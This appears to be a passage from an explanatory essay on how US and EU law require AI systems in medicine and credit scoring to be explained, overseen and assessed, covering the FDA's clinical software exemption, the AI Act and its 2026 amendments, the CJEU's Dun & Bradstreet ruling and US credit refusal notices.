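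### Two versions of the hospital alert

Suppose a company sells the hospital two products, the familiar alert and a tool that helps doctors plan care for patients about to go home.

| | Urgent alert | Discharge adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Output | An alarm that Mrs Jones may deteriorate within 24 hours | A list of follow-up options, such as a clinic appointment or a nurse's visit |
| Inputs | Age, lactate, hourly heart rate and oxygen readings | Age, diagnoses, latest routine readings and blood tests |
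| Time to review | Minutes | Most of a day |
| Can a good explanation exempt it? | No | Yes |

One of the FDA's examples closely matches the alert. It is software that analyses hourly heart rate and oxygen readings and warns staff that a patient is deteriorating. The FDA classifies it as a device because the hourly readings form a pattern and because the alarm supports an urgent decision. The company could not avoid this classification by removing the hourly readings, because the FDA also treats software as a device if it uses ordinary medical information to warn of a life-threatening condition such as sepsis.

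The five-layer explanation of Mrs Jones's flag would therefore make no difference to the alert's legal status, however useful the nurse found it. (A device in law has not necessarily had a review in practice, as the case of the Epic Deterioration Index showed.)

The discharge adviser can be exempt from regulation if it shows the doctor its inputs, the studies behind it and how Mrs Jones compares with the patients in those studies. An explanation that reads only "clinic appointment, based on machine learning from 100,000 patients" would not qualify it for the exemption, for the same reasons that the mammogram software does not qualify.

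### Is reading a summary the same as reviewing the basis?

A doctor can properly review software that applies a clinical guideline, because they can compare the guideline's criteria with the patient's record and notice if the software has applied a rule wrongly.

A learned model doesn't rest on a guideline that the doctor can read. The doctor may read that the developers used data from 40,000 patients and that the model identified 75% of those who later returned to hospital, but can't confirm either figure or tell whether the model gave sensible weight to Mrs Jones's age. Critics can fairly object that the doctor has reviewed only the seller's summary of the basis for the recommendation. A doctor who accepts that summary is relying on the company, but Congress exempted the software on the understanding that the doctor would not have to rely on it.

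The FDA partly answers this by asking for more than a summary. In another of its examples, software that ranks treatments for depression stays regulated because it does not supply the full reports of the clinical studies it uses or identify the studies that best match the patient. Such details let doctors catch some errors, such as a misleading breathing rate, but won't reveal flaws in the company's testing. An auditor with access to the company's records could find those flaws, but exempt software doesn't need an audit.

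The exemption also depends on what the software is meant to enable, so it still applies even if busy doctors accept every recommendation without reading further. Experiments on overreliance suggest that many doctors would accept wrong recommendations.

The exemption is easy to defend for software that applies published guidelines, but harder to defend for learned models, because such a tool could reach patients without an outside assessment or a user who can really check it. The federal model-card requirement would have helped a little, but it is about to end.

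### Europe asks for both

The EU's AI Act requires both understanding and assessment for the systems it classes as high-risk. A system is high-risk if it has a use listed in the Act, such as judging whether people are creditworthy. It is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs outside assessment under other EU law, as most medical software of this kind does. A credit score and a hospital alert are therefore both high-risk, but under different rules.

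Article 13 of the Act requires the makers of high-risk systems ("providers") to design them so that the organisations using them ("deployers") can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its known limits and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. Information that helps explain an output is required only "where applicable". Article 13 therefore focuses more on what an output means than on why the system produced it.

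The article doesn't specify which measure of accuracy to give. The alert's supplier might state only that it is 80% sensitive and 90% specific, and leave the hospital to discover that only 14% of flagged patients deteriorate. The hospital could argue that those two figures don't enable a nurse to interpret a flag. The hospital's reading seems better, but it is untested because the article does not yet apply to such alerts.

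Article 14 requires providers to design systems so that human overseers can interpret outputs correctly and override them. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Authority matters as much as skill, because a nurse who can tell that a flag is wrong is a poor safeguard if hospital policy requires a transfer to intensive care anyway.

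These duties protect people at work more than people at home. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, defines "deployer" to exclude anyone who uses a system for a personal, non-professional purpose, so nobody has to make sure that a person typing their symptoms into a chatbot is competent to oversee it.

### Who does the assessing?

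Article 43 covers conformity assessment, which means showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. For credit scoring and most other listed uses, the provider assesses its own system, which is closer to making a promise than to getting a certificate from an independent assessor. Regulators can investigate later, but no outsider has to examine the system before it goes on sale.

The hospital alert gets more scrutiny because its provider follows the procedure in medical-device law. This procedure normally involves a notified body, the kind of organisation that approved PIP's breast implants. The assessment has to cover the AI Act's requirements as well as those for medical devices.

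Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses the output of a listed system to make a decision that seriously affects them. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. A loan applicant would have this right, but Mrs Jones generally would not, because ordinary ward alerts are not on the list, although systems for triaging emergency patients are. The difference makes some sense, because Mrs Jones has a doctor to ask and a notified body has examined the alert, while the loan applicant may have neither an adviser nor an outside assessor.

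### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation left Articles 13, 14, 26 and 86 unchanged but postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems.

| Rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Article 4, on staff's knowledge of AI | Since 2 February 2025, with weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
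| Article 86, on explanations for affected people | Since 2 August 2026, at least on paper |
| Articles 13, 14 and 26, for credit scoring and other listed uses | From 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| Articles 13, 14 and 26, for medical devices and other regulated products | From 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

Article 86 gives rights to people affected by high-risk systems, but the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until December 2027. A lender could argue that no system counts as high-risk before then, so an applicant who wants an explanation now would do better to use data protection law.

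The amendments also weakened Article 4, the Act's general rule on technical skill. It used to require organisations to do their best to ensure that their staff had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". Now they must take measures to help staff develop that literacy, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level. The European Union explained that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones.

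This is probably a smaller loss than it sounds. Even 20 hours of general training did not fully protect physicians from a chatbot's bad advice. Knowing how one particular alert behaves is likely to help a nurse more, and Article 26 covers that kind of competence. But until Article 26 applies, the Act's main rule on staff competence does not guarantee any level of it.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticizes the amendments for a different reason, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are more cosmetic than substantive and mainly gave the EU more time. This is a fair description of the postponement, but not of the change to Article 4.

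Some systems may never have to comply. If a company sells at least one copy of an alert before August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A hospital could still buy such an alert in 2032. This exemption gives companies a reason to avoid redesigning ageing models. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

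The amendments also allow the Commission to limit the Act's requirements for regulated products, including Articles 13 and 14, where other EU law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify the cases. It can't limit Article 26 in this way, so hospitals will still need competent overseers.

The delay is partly due to late technical standards. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on how providers manage quality. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. But the one published so far, like ISO/IEC 42001, can't show how often an alert is right.

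### A refused phone contract

The most detailed ruling on explanations for affected people concerns a customer known as CK. An Austrian operator refused CK a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that CK was not creditworthy.

CK asked how the agency had reached this result. The agency replied that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed suggested that CK's credit was very good. CK needed no technical skill to see that this score was inconsistent with the refusal.

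An Austrian court decided in October 2019 that the agency had not explained itself properly. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, thought the agency had done enough. CK then went to a Vienna court, which appointed an expert to work out what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given each factor, and scores for other people from the six months before and after, so that CK could check the agency's answer.

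The Vienna court asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, what the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, because its main purpose is to let people give their view of the decision and contest it.

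Neither a complex formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), they should also be able to understand how the company used the data. The company must explain the system even if it is complicated.

The judges suggested that it could be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result, which is known as a counterfactual explanation. CK might learn, for instance, that the score would have been high enough after two more years at the same address.

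However, a clear counterfactual can be false, and CK had already received one account that didn't match the result. Checking a counterfactual might require the formula or other people's scores, which the company might call trade secrets or private data. The Court ruled that the company must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk.

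So the affected person gets an explanation they can understand, and an institution with access to the details can check it. This division of labour is sensible but slow. The ruling came more than five years after the first Austrian court had agreed with CK, and the Vienna court still had to apply it.

The ruling concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under a 2023 judgment about the German agency SCHUFA, this includes a credit score if another company "draws strongly" on it to decide about a contract. A phone company can't avoid the rule by having an employee read out the score. But if a nurse examines Mrs Jones before deciding what to do, the ruling would not normally cover that decision.

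### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since long before machine learning. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) explained in *Circular 2023-03* (2023) that the reasons must be specific, must be the principal ones, and must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. Telling applicants only that they fell short of the lender's pass mark is not enough. The reasons help applicants correct mistakes or improve their credit, and they help expose discrimination.

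The CFPB applied this to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it said that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence* (2023) reports that the 2023 circular barred lenders from ticking the nearest reason on a sample form if that reason was inaccurate or too vague. Cooley's *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications* (2023) gives the example of a lender that refuses someone because of where they shopped. "Purchasing history" would be too vague, and the lender would have to give details such as the type of shop or goods.

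The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, according to the National Consumer Law Center's page *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). The CFPB's own page for *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) shows that it has archived the later one too. Withdrawing guidance doesn't repeal the law it interprets, so lenders still have to give specific and accurate reasons. But an applicant given "purchasing history" as a reason would now have less official support for calling it too vague.

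Choosing the principal reasons is harder than it sounds. Suppose a lender requires 120 points, and an applicant has 100:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for people who just passed | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card debt | 20 | 45 | 50 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 35 | 65 |
| Past payments | 50 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 100 | 125 | 165 |

The official commentary on Regulation B permits comparing the applicant with either people who barely passed or all applicants. The applicant falls furthest short on card debt in the first comparison and on credit history in the second. Both answers are accurate, but card debt is more useful to know about because the applicant can pay it off.

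The commentary also allows a lender to name a factor, such as "length of credit history", without saying how it counted against the applicant. This applicant would learn more from the kind of explanation the European judges suggested, which might show that cutting card debt from 4,000 to 1,500 would have added the missing 20 points. However, American applicants get their reasons without asking, while CK had to request an explanation and then go to court.

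### How much skill does each rule assume?

| Rule | Who has to understand | Skill assumed | Who checks the system or the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US exemption for clinical software | A health professional | Clinical training, and enough statistics to read a validation study | Often nobody outside the company |
| US regulation of devices | Mainly the regulator | Medicine, statistics, machine learning | The FDA |
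| AI Act, for a hospital alert | The overseer whom the hospital chooses | Competence with that system | A notified body, as a rule |
| AI Act, for credit scoring | The lender's overseer and the applicant | Competence with that system for the overseer, none for the applicant | The provider, with regulators able to step in later |
| GDPR right to an explanation | The affected person | None beyond reading plain language | An authority or court, if there is a dispute |
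| US credit notices | The applicant | None beyond reading plain language | Regulators and courts |

None of these rules requires a nurse, a patient or a loan applicant to know machine learning. The American exemption for clinical software requires the most of users. A doctor has to judge from the description of a study whether a tool will work for their own patients, a kind of reasoning that most of the doctors and medical students surveyed by Lakhlifi and colleagues got wrong. The exemption also requires this skill for tools that no regulator has reviewed first. The FDA expects less of the nurse who uses the urgent alert, because it doesn't treat the nurse's review as a substitute for its own.

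The rules for affected people rightly assume almost no technical skill, since loan applicants aren't chosen for their expertise. This means more work for the company. A lender with a complex model may need a good data scientist to find the two or three reasons that really explain a refusal, and a good writer to put them in a letter.

Lawmakers have paid much less attention to whether people understand what they receive. The AI Act requires overseers to be able to interpret outputs correctly but sets no test for this. A lender can send an accurate notice that half its applicants misread. The FDA comes closest, saying that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether doctors can review the basis of a recommendation. For a simple test, a developer could show the screen to 50 nurses, ask how many patients out of 100 with the displayed flag will deteriorate, and count the right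 answers.
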